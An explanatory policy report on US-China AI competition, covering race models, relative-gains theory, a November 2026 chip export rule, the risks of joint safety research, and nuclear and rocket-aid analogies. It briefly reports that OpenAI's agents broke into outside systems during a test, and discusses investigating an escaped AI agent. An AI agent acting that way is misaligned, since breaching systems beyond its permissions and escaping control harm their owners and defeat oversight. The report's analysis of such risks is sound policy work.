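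Several companies also share the buffer. OpenAI may be many months ahead of its Chinese competitors but only weeks ahead of Anthropic or Google, so it can't safely slow down on its own even if the country can. Amodei answers that democracies can use law to manage competition among their own companies. His argument therefore depends on domestic rules that the United States had largely not adopted by November 2026.

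Cooperation with China could make the buffer more useful, because a leader that slows down keeps its lead if its rival slows down too. Someone who wants time for caution has a reason to seek an agreement if it doesn't take up more time than it saves.

### Whether cooperation shrinks the lead

American officials are wary of such agreements because of past experience. According to the Los Angeles Times, they now believe that the terms of China's entry to the World Trade Organization, and the Obama administration's negotiations with Beijing on cybersecurity, put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler says the administration must approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests".

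Chinese officials have the opposite fear. Jake Sullivan has said that they see American proposals for limits as a trap, which makes sense for a country that is behind. If both sides stop at today's level of capability, the United States keeps its lead and China gives up the chance to catch up. American policy gives Beijing some grounds for suspicion. McGuire, for example, testified that export controls are critical to maintaining American leadership.

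Washington fears that a deal would help China catch up, while Beijing fears that one would prevent it from doing so. Both can be right because they have different deals in mind. Sharing knowledge tends to narrow the gap between two countries, since the leader usually has more to teach, whereas a cap on capability tends to preserve it. Warning the other government about an escaped AI agent has little effect on the gap, because the warning mostly identifies which computers to disconnect.

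*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side would lose by breaking it. But when the prize for coming first is large, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

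Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods is a harder case, because a good test of a dangerous ability can also help a laboratory develop that ability. But it would transfer no chips, the shortage Chinese scientists complain about most. Joint work on models would give away more, and American policy is moving against it. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

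### Relative gains

International relations scholars argued over a general version of this problem at the end of the Cold War. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco replied to colleagues who thought cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation. He argued that even when a state expects no cheating, it may refuse a deal that would benefit it if its partner would benefit more, because the partner may later become an enemy and could use the extra strength against it. A state's relative gain is what it gains compared with its rival.

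A joint safety project might be worth 3 to the leading state and 5 to its rival. If the leader considers only its own gain, it accepts. If it also counts the rival's gain as a loss to itself, multiplied by a number k that represents how threatening that gain is, the project is worth 3 − 5k to the leader, which is positive only when k is below 0.6. At k = 0.4 the project is worth 1 and the leader accepts. At k = 0.8 it is worth −1, so the leader turns down a project that would have benefited both sides.

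Grieco's own formula is milder. It subtracts only the difference between the two gains, so the project is worth 3 − k(5 − 3), or 3 − 2k, to the leader, which refuses only if k is above 1.5. If each side gains 3, Grieco's leader always accepts because the difference is zero, but a leader that counts its rival's whole gain as a loss refuses once k exceeds 1. Much American opposition to helping China with AI sounds like the harsher version.

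Negotiators can sometimes solve the problem by changing the terms. If they rearrange the project so that each side gains 4, the total gain stays the same, and the harsher leader will accept the deal at any k up to 1, rather than only up to 0.6.

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the worry is strongest when there are only two states and weakens quickly as others join. A state that refuses a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others. If the leader worries equally about its rival and a third power that gains nothing from the project, its competitors gain 2.5 on average, and the harsher tipping point rises from 0.6 to 1.2. This only partly answers the worry about advanced AI, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else.

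Robert Powell's reply, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), assumes that states care only about their own gains and asks when they would still worry about a rival's. If the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war tempting, a rival can turn a temporary advantage into conquest, and cooperation breaks down. If those losses are too high for war to be worth fighting, the same two states can accept unequal gains.

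On Powell's account, k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, depends on what the rival can do with its gain. It should therefore vary with the kind of AI cooperation, from close to zero for a warning that an agent has escaped to high for a method of training better models. Nuclear weapons should also keep k low between the United States and China, because nuclear war would be ruinous for both. An AI system powerful enough to overcome nuclear deterrence would be an exception, which is why people who expect superintelligence soon tend to worry more about relative gains than people who don't.

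### Racing to the Precipice

Grieco, Snidal and Powell ask whether rivals will cooperate. A separate group of models describes how dangerous the race becomes if rivals don't cooperate, and how that danger changes when one side learns more about the other.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

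A safe win is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. When a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

The model is simplest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives:

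s = μ / (e × n)

Safety therefore falls as enmity grows or more teams enter the race. It rises with μ, because a higher μ makes skill matter more to winning and cutting corners matter less.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', each sets its safety at s = x / (en − e + 1) in equilibrium, so weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team wins and sets its safety at s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It has no need to be less cautious, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting corners to overtake it.

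Putting numbers into these formulas for two teams gives the following chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot (μ = 2), high enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters a lot (μ = 2), moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters little (μ = 0.5), moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

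Ignorance is safest in every row. In the first two rows, openness about the rival's capability is the most dangerous condition because two evenly matched teams can discover how close they are. Private knowledge is less dangerous there because a reckless team wins only when both teams are weak. In the last row, openness is safer than private knowledge.

The formula s = Δ / e is a precise version of Amodei's argument, since a leader with a bigger lead can be more careful. It also shows a drawback of transparency. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.8 supports a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.3 supports only 0.3. If Trump believes America is more than a year ahead, and an exchange of test results convinces him that Chan's "several months" is nearer the truth, the model suggests he would want American companies to take more risks.

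Lower enmity between rivals reduces the danger in every version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, and they recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They also point out that teams able to make agreements could escape the equilibrium altogether. The model assumes that no such agreement exists, so its results describe the danger that an agreement would have to remove.

### Knowledge of a rival's progress

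In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states again trade safety against performance, but a state that is ahead by d in performance wins with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the stronger state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. A low m suits a technology that nobody yet knows how to build, while a high m is appropriate when how to build it is clear and the better-funded programme will probably succeed first.

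Decisive races are more dangerous under most conditions, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Learning about a rival can calm a race by showing that the two states are far apart, or intensify it by showing that they are close. In one example with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above 6, and less risky below that. Sharing information about progress is therefore a good idea if AI is still an uncertain science, but a bad one if both governments believe that a few more months of work will decide the race.

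The paper's historical examples illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, and the US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind. The United States rushed to build its own missiles and discovered in 1961 that it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information would have removed much of the reason to hurry. It had the opposite effect in 1957, when the public success of the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed Washington that the two countries were close, and President Eisenhower sped up a programme he had treated as a low priority. The modellers chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases make its logic plausible but do not show how often each effect dominates.

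Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's tests are dangerous too. Let the winner's precautions count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. When neither state knows its capability, the level of safety each chooses is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), where e is again enmity. This is because each state's precautions now partly protect a victory that may go to its rival. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally (γ = 0.5) and enmity is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.55, so each state takes only a little over half the precautions it otherwise would, unless safety was already at its maximum.

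The assumption that any competitor can cause harm fits AI better than the assumption that only the winner can. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during a test, well before anyone had won the race, and a Chinese laboratory could have the same kind of accident. A lead over that laboratory would not make it more careful.

### When shared safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, presents the most direct challenge to safety cooperation. It models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. They can deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, or a weaker version that they understand well and is less likely to cause a disaster. The payoff is −1 for both states if there is a disaster, −e for a state that loses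 the race, and 0 for a state that wins.

Safety research makes the powerful version less dangerous each time someone uses it. It also makes the powerful version more tempting, an effect known as risk compensation. In one example enmity is 0.3, and one state starts ahead of the other. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster per attempt. The behaviour of the two states depends on the risk of the powerful version:

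- Above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both choose the weaker version if the laggard catches up.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both use the powerful version if they draw level.
- Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version they have at every stage.

Suppose American researchers share a discovery that makes each use of the powerful version safer, cutting the risk of disaster from 21% to 16%. Two states that were holding back now both deploy the powerful version, and the total chance of disaster goes up. Further improvements then reduce the total, because no state is still holding back.

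Stafford and colleagues see autonomous weapons as a possible case. Major armed forces have avoided fully autonomous weapons for fear that they would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough even though substantial risks remain. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share results until the work has greatly improved safety, or focus on making a less powerful alternative safer.

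In their model, states with high enmity are already willing to deploy dangerous versions of AI, so better safety is more likely to reduce the total risk. Sharing safety research is most likely to backfire between moderate competitors who would otherwise have waited to deploy. On this narrow point, the model supports the reverse of the usual political instinct to share with friends and withhold from enemies. It leaves out the possibility that the research also makes the rival's AI more powerful.

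In the paper, a big lead is also not always safe. If the laggard has no real chance, it gives up and the leader can be careful. But a laggard that hates losing and has a decent chance with its cruder technology will gamble on it now, and the leader may then take more risks to finish before that gamble goes wrong. Whether a gap is more dangerous than a tie depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's cruder version produces a result. The gap is more dangerous when that figure is high, and the tie when it is low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* is consistent with this, though behaviour in an artificial race is weak evidence about governments.

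McGuire thinks China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. If he is right, China is the kind of laggard the paper warns about, and export controls that slow it down but leave it a chance of winning could make it more reckless. Controls strong enough to make it give up would have the opposite effect. The paper suggests that reducing enmity may work better than managing the gap in either direction, because higher enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in the model and often raises it.

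All three models favour the objection by assuming a single finishing line with a prize for crossing it first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead lets the winner's advantage vary from nothing to winner-takes-all. In its model, governments choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and it argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. But pausing together requires each side to see that the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, finds that when they can't monitor each other well, the race turns into a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to quit.

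### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced its most important new chip controls of the year. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. Commerce's export control office presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

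A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of computing capacity. That is roughly equal to 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre already owns if it starts renting them to Chinese customers. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. The rule came into force on 19 November, the day of the Trump-Xi meeting, according to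 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule. Bessent pushed it through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He was therefore tightening controls and preparing a safety dialogue in the same month. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes and protect American leadership.

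Domestic politics may explain the timing better than strategy does. VOA reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia. Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets Commerce's unusual statement about who wrote the rule as a sign that American agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

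A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the measures economic coercion and said they went against understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Neither ministry's reported statement threatened to abandon the AI dialogue. Two days later, Xi received Trump warmly and called for more communication on AI's safety risks.

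The United States could therefore tighten its most valuable controls without losing the summit or, as far as is publicly known, the dialogue. This is evidence against the claim that talking to China requires Washington to give up its lead, but it is weaker evidence that competition leaves cooperation unharmed. The Straits Times expected the chip dispute to affect the first AI dialogue, and Chinese officials who already suspected that American safety proposals were meant to hold China back had a new reason to think so. Beijing could also retaliate outside AI, since the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

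## How joint safety work can strengthen a rival

Governments can exclude chips and model weights from a safety agreement, but knowledge is harder to exclude because engineers who work together to make a system safer also teach each other how it works.

### Four risks in four kinds of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort safety research by what a state risks when it works with a rival. The 22 researchers include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Robert Trager, who helped build several of the race models described earlier. They see four risks:

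- Joint work could push forward what the best AI anywhere can do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is a safety technique that also improves performance.
- It could help the rival catch up, either through the results or through the knowledge and equipment that partners share along the way.
- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's networks need to know those networks in depth.
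- It could give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

A state concerned about relative gains will worry most about helping its rival catch up, but a state that fears AI itself may object to any research that makes models more capable, even research it would do alone.

Bucknall and colleagues then consider four areas of work. Verification research develops ways to confirm claims about AI, such as how much computing power was used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure means shared tools, from testing software to large computers. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The table summarizes their assessments.

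| Area | Advancing AI everywhere | Helping the rival in particular | Exposing other secrets | Openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely if it only confirms a claim, though some mathematical methods could uncover new properties of a model | Avoidable if partners check only facts they all know already | A concern for work on chips and data centres | A partner could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance |
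| Shared protocols | Little risk on established topics | Minimal where all partners have the same knowledge | Avoidable by leaving out national security topics | No direct access to AI systems, but states can bend standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Tools for safety research can speed up other research, though many such tools already exist | Possible, but partners can more easily see a rival's progress on a shared system | High if it builds on national systems, low for general testing software | Partners could tamper with tools or misuse computing power |
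| Evaluations | Little direct effect, though developers may chase a high score on a hard test | High for methods that draw out a model's best performance on dangerous tasks | High for hacking skills, low for false or biased content | Low for joint test questions, higher when partners get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. They argue that a verifier only has to check a claim someone has already made. If a company says it trained a model on a particular set of documents, the verifier needs only to confirm or refute that, whereas an evaluator might try to find out from scratch what the model learned from. Partners can also limit what their instruments pick up. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries photographed each other's territory from the air with certified sensors whose resolution they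 had agreed on beforehand.

Protocols carry less risk because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. For example, two governments could agree on a standard for protecting model weights while each kept its own defences secret. Countries have done something similar with international standards for encryption equipment. A common definition of an AI incident would also be a protocol. Its absence is the most obvious gap in the US-China agreement of September 2026, and the two countries would give away little by agreeing on one.

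However, the low rating for protocols is partly true by definition, because partners who write down only what they all know can't learn much from each other. An exchange is most useful when one side knows something the other doesn't, which is also when it is most likely to strengthen a rival. The rating for verification applies to research, whereas inspecting data centres and chips raises harder problems of secrecy.

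A rival can copy shared software and run it at home, where nobody else can see what it is doing. This weakens one argument for worrying less about infrastructure, which is that a rival is less likely to gain a secret advantage from a shared system because its partners would notice. That argument may still hold for a shared computer.

Bucknall and colleagues rank areas of cooperation by informed judgment of their risks, without estimating the probability or size of any harm. They did not study the benefits of each area or try to identify the best ones, so a government could not choose among them from the ranking alone. In a hypothetical case, a state that works with a rival on protocols loses 1 unit of advantage and gains 2 in safety, for a net gain of 1. If it works on joint evaluations instead, it loses 5 and gains 15, for a net gain of 10. The state would be better off choosing evaluations,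 even though they are the riskier area.

### Comparing tests of hacking skill

Hacking is a natural subject for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed, especially after the events of July, but it is also one of the most awkward.

Suppose each government wants to know whether a new model could break into a hospital's network on its own. Its evaluators set up 100 practice computers with security flaws and count how many the model can break into. When they only ask it to try, it breaks into 15. They then give it hacking software, let it keep notes, refine their instructions and let it retry after a failure, and it breaks into 50.

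Evaluators use elicitation, meaning any method that draws out a model's best performance, because criminals will not stop at a simple request. But evaluators who find such a method for hacking have also found a way to make the model much better at it. Bucknall and colleagues give a harmless example of how easily these methods spread. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

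Some of the information the two governments need to compare their test results is safe to share. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success each time it attacks a particular computer. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. One government could report 10% and the other 88% for the same model, and both would be right. They should therefore tell each other how many attempts they allowed, how long each lasted, whether a person helped and what counted as success. A rival learns almost nothing about hacking from these details.

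Both sides could also share overall scores and the score at which each would delay a release. Practice computers with old, published flaws are also fairly safe to share, since any competent hacker can already look those flaws up. To run the tests, they could use public tools such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot, which a network of government AI safety institutes has used in a joint testing trial.

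The instructions and tools that raised the score from 15 to 50 are sensitive because a rival could try them on its own model the same day. A full record of a successful attack is just as sensitive, because anyone who reads it can repeat the attack. Evaluators should also withhold any practice system that copies the computers of a real hospital or power company, since the real ones may have the same flaws.

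Unpublished test tasks are harder to classify because, although they don't teach a model to hack, a rival could use them to check whether its own attempts to train a better hacker were working. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers could use tests as a guide in this way. A rival could also train its model on the tasks, which would inflate the model's score and make the test useless. Researchers have built early versions of secure test environments that keep the questions private. A government could let its rival submit a model to such a system and receive only a score. It would have to limit the number of submissions, because a rival that could submit a new version every day could still use the scores to guide its training.

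Keeping elicitation methods secret makes test results hard to interpret. If China reports that a model solved 15 tasks, American officials can't tell whether the model is weak or the Chinese testers failed to bring out its full abilities. Both countries could test the same freely downloadable model on the same set of older tasks, each using its own secret methods, and compare scores. If the Americans get it to solve 40 tasks and the Chinese get it to solve 25, both learn that Chinese tests probably underestimate other models as well. China also learns that better methods exist, but not what they are.

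This arrangement depends on honesty, since either side could hide its best methods to seem less skilled than it is. It would still be safer than having engineers from both countries test an unreleased model together. Joint testing may require giving a partner special access to the model and the systems around it, and a hostile partner could compromise both.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain why, drawing on *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

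A Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission could have killed millions of Americans, so Washington had a strong interest in Soviet missiles having locks that prevented unauthorized launches. A lock doesn't improve a missile's range, accuracy or explosive power. It might encourage a government to spread its weapons more widely, because it would worry less about losing control of them, but that risk would come from the government's response to better safety rather than from leaked technology.

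Ding also looks at cases where the United States refused. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided against sharing PALs with China in the early 1990s, for fear that China would learn too much about American weapons. After 11 September 2001, the Bush administration considered offering PALs to Pakistan. Many government experts were in favour because they thought Pakistan's weapons were especially vulnerable to terrorists. Others had the same fear as Clinton's officials, and the administration concluded that the law did not allow it to share the locks.

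The emphasis on simplicity helps to explain these refusals. The first American locks were fairly basic devices, but engineers built later ones deep into the weapon's electronics. It is hard to explain how such a lock works without discussing the warhead around it, or to fit one to a foreign warhead without learning about that warhead. The recipient may also fear sabotage. According to the New York Times, Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a secret switch that would disable their weapons.

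The United States still helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons and materials, spending almost $100 million and supplying equipment such as night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. This protected the weapons from thieves without requiring either country to discuss how the weapons worked. In AI, a similar form of help would be advice on protecting a data centre from intruders, which a company could follow without showing anyone its models.

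The Soviet case shows that a state can give an enemy a safety device without obviously strengthening that enemy. It is less clear how much the device helped. No Soviet officer is known to have launched a nuclear weapon without authorization, but the Soviet Union had many other controls, and its leaders had strong reasons to develop their own locks.

### Advice after a rocket crash

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed into a hillside 22 seconds after take-off. It was carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other accounts reported about 100. It was the third time in 38 months that a Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite had failed. A leading insurance broker told the Chinese that insurers would not cover more launches without an independent review of the accident.

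China's state launch company asked a Loral executive, Wah Lim, to lead the review. He recruited engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, along with several European and retired experts. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing that spring.

The Chinese investigators blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance system. Lim's team replied that this did not fully explain the rocket's flight data. They pointed to two other possible faults and recommended testing all three. They also advised the Chinese to improve quality control, reconsider how they tested equipment for the stresses of flight, and add backup parts. After running the tests, the Chinese engineers abandoned their original explanation and traced the crash to bad wiring in an amplifier, in one of the places the reviewers had suggested.

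Loral had American licences for the launch, but neither covered an accident investigation. No US official attended the meetings or read the report before the team faxed it to China. A Defense Department analyst learned of it from an article in a trade newspaper, and the State Department then told the companies to stop.

American agencies disagreed about how much harm the review had done, so the government set up a joint team in 1998 to settle this. The team concluded that the Chinese might have found the fault sooner because of the review, and that the advice could make their rockets more reliable. It was most concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure. They could use that method on any rocket or missile, whereas the amplifier fault affected only one guidance system.

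Loral told the State Department that its staff had acted in good faith and that any harm to American interests appeared to be minimal. Hughes denied that its employees had exported anything without permission. But the Defense Department found a serious violation of export controls. The Congressional Research Service (2001) wrote that at least three classified studies had reportedly found harm to national security.

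In December 1998 a committee led by Representative Christopher Cox unanimously approved a classified report on China's acquisition of American technology. The public version, known as the Cox Report, accused the satellite makers of passing on missile design information and know-how without the required licences. It said this had made Chinese rockets more reliable for civilian and military use. *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999), a Chinese reply that the Federation of American Scientists put online, rejected the claim that China had stolen space technology through accident investigations. Some American experts also criticised the report, including Lewis Franklin, who challenged its missile and space allegations in an assessment that Stanford University published the same year.

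There is good evidence that the review helped China find the fault, since the Chinese changed their explanation after running the tests that Lim's team had recommended. They might have found it anyway, but probably later. The evidence that the review improved Chinese missiles is much weaker. The joint team said only that it "could" improve their reliability.

China reported 28 successful launches in a row after its failures of the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a later edition of the same report. At a failure rate of one in ten, the chance of 28 straight successes would have been 0.9²⁸, or about 5%, and at one in twenty, about 24%. The rockets therefore probably did become more reliable, but Chinese engineers had strong commercial reasons to improve them even without American advice, so the launch record doesn't show whether that advice helped.

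The affair had clearer consequences in the United States. Congress moved control of satellite export licences back to the State Department in 1999. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing agreed to pay $32 million the next year. A careless transfer can also make it harder to continue more careful cooperation. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had been meeting since the mid-1990s to discuss subjects such as guarding nuclear materials, but those exchanges ended amid the wider accusations of Chinese spying.

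### Peaceful nuclear aid and weapons programmes

Civil nuclear aid provides a large set of cases for studying this risk. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in 1953, and the idea later became part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons would get help with peaceful nuclear technology, but that help risked making weapons easier to build.

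*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries receiving civil nuclear aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of aid that seemed innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is more widely available than aid from any one government. Using a record of the agency's technical projects since 1972, they found that countries were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the series of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. The effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. They argue that some aid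 makes a weapons programme cheaper. Parts of the fuel cycle are especially useful for this, because a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb.

Very few countries ever start a weapons programme, so an increase in likelihood needs careful interpretation. Suppose a country without aid has a 0.2% chance of starting one in any year, and aid triples that to 0.6%. Over 20 years, its chance of starting a programme rises from about 4% to about 11%. Aid would then be a serious danger, even though almost nine in ten recipients would not start a programme in that time. These figures are illustrative and do not come from either study.

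The main difficulty with such studies is working out what causes what. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, and in that case its ambition explains both the aid and the weapons programme. Researchers can control for a country's wealth or dangerous neighbours, but not for plans its leaders kept secret.

*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. It found very little support for the idea that concern about the spread of nuclear weapons explained who helped whom. Suppliers therefore don't seem to have chosen recipients mainly for being safe, and the results may be a better guide to the aid governments actually gave than to what a more careful supplier could achieve.

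Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as *Spreading Temptation*. Kroenig had found in statistical work that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive help, such as plants that can produce bomb material. His finding is closer to Brown and Kaplow's than to Fuhrmann's claim that even ordinary training and research reactors are dangerous.

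Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, argues that civil nuclear aid may often hold back a developing country's weapons work, using Yugoslavia under Tito as his main case (Hymans 2011). His argument is about the ability to build weapons, while much of the statistical work is about decisions to try. Both could be right about the same country if aid encouraged its leaders to want a bomb but left its scientists no better at making one.

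*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that nuclear power programmes also create political obstacles to building weapons. A country with nuclear power stations has more contact with foreign suppliers and inspectors, who may notice a secret weapons programme. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because it may depend on foreign fuel and equipment. So even if aid makes weapons technically easier to build, it could also discourage a country from trying.

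These studies give the strongest grounds for caution about help with producing nuclear material. The case against providing research reactors and training is weaker because it relies more on Fuhrmann's broad correlation, which a country's existing nuclear ambitions could partly explain.

### Why some transfers were safer

Help given for a peaceful purpose can still strengthen a rival. The engineers who reviewed the 1996 crash wanted to stop rockets from failing, but more reliable rockets also make better missiles. The early PALs were safer to share because a lock has few other uses. Before sharing a safety method, a government should therefore ask what else its rival could do with it. A rival could do little harm with a definition of an AI incident, but it could use a method that triples a model's success at hacking to carry out attacks, even if evaluators developed the method only to find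 out how dangerous the model was.

The amount of contact also mattered. American officials could explain a simple lock without working alongside Soviet weapons designers, but Lim's team spent days questioning Chinese engineers about their work, which also showed them how to investigate a failure. The same could easily happen if American and Chinese experts investigated an escaped AI agent together. Going through American monitoring tools and the model's internal records with Chinese colleagues would reveal much more than a warning would.

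It also helps if officials decide in advance what their experts may say. In 1996 the companies had more to gain from successful launches than from guarding American missile secrets, and Loral wanted a quick answer because it had another satellite waiting for a Chinese rocket. Nobody in the room was responsible for limiting what the engineers said. Government monitors might have let them say that the Chinese explanation didn't fit the data but stopped them from teaching the Chinese how to look for a better one, though that line would have been difficult to draw in the middle of a technical conversation.

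A supplier of civil nuclear aid can stop delivering fuel or spare parts if the recipient starts building a bomb, and that threat may discourage the recipient from trying. Most AI cooperation would lack this safeguard, because nobody can take back a testing method once a rival has read it. Shared computing power is closer to nuclear fuel, since whoever runs the machines can cut off a partner that misuses them. Bucknall and colleagues consider infrastructure a harder area for cooperation than protocols, but a computer that stays under its owner's control could be safer to share than a written description of how to get the best out of a model.

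## Verification, secrecy and cheating

Governments can arrange joint research so that the partners see little of each other's secret work. Secrets are harder to protect during inspections, because inspectors who see too little cannot tell whether a state is keeping its promises. A state that agrees to limit its AI projects has to let its rival inspect some of them, and the rival may use what it learns.

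### The transparency-security trade-off

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because the inspections needed to prove compliance would also reveal things that could help an enemy, such as a gap in a base's defences. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should prefer a deal that gives each of them what an arms race would, at less cost. The usual explanation for the lack of such deals is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

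An agreement has to meet two conditions. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating is not worth the risk. They must also learn so little else that their own government would rather keep the agreement than exploit what they have found. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so two states that would both gain from a deal cannot make one.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspectors could learn nothing except whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could accept perfect monitoring without becoming less secure. Its rival would notice any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so the rival would lose nothing by agreeing to one.

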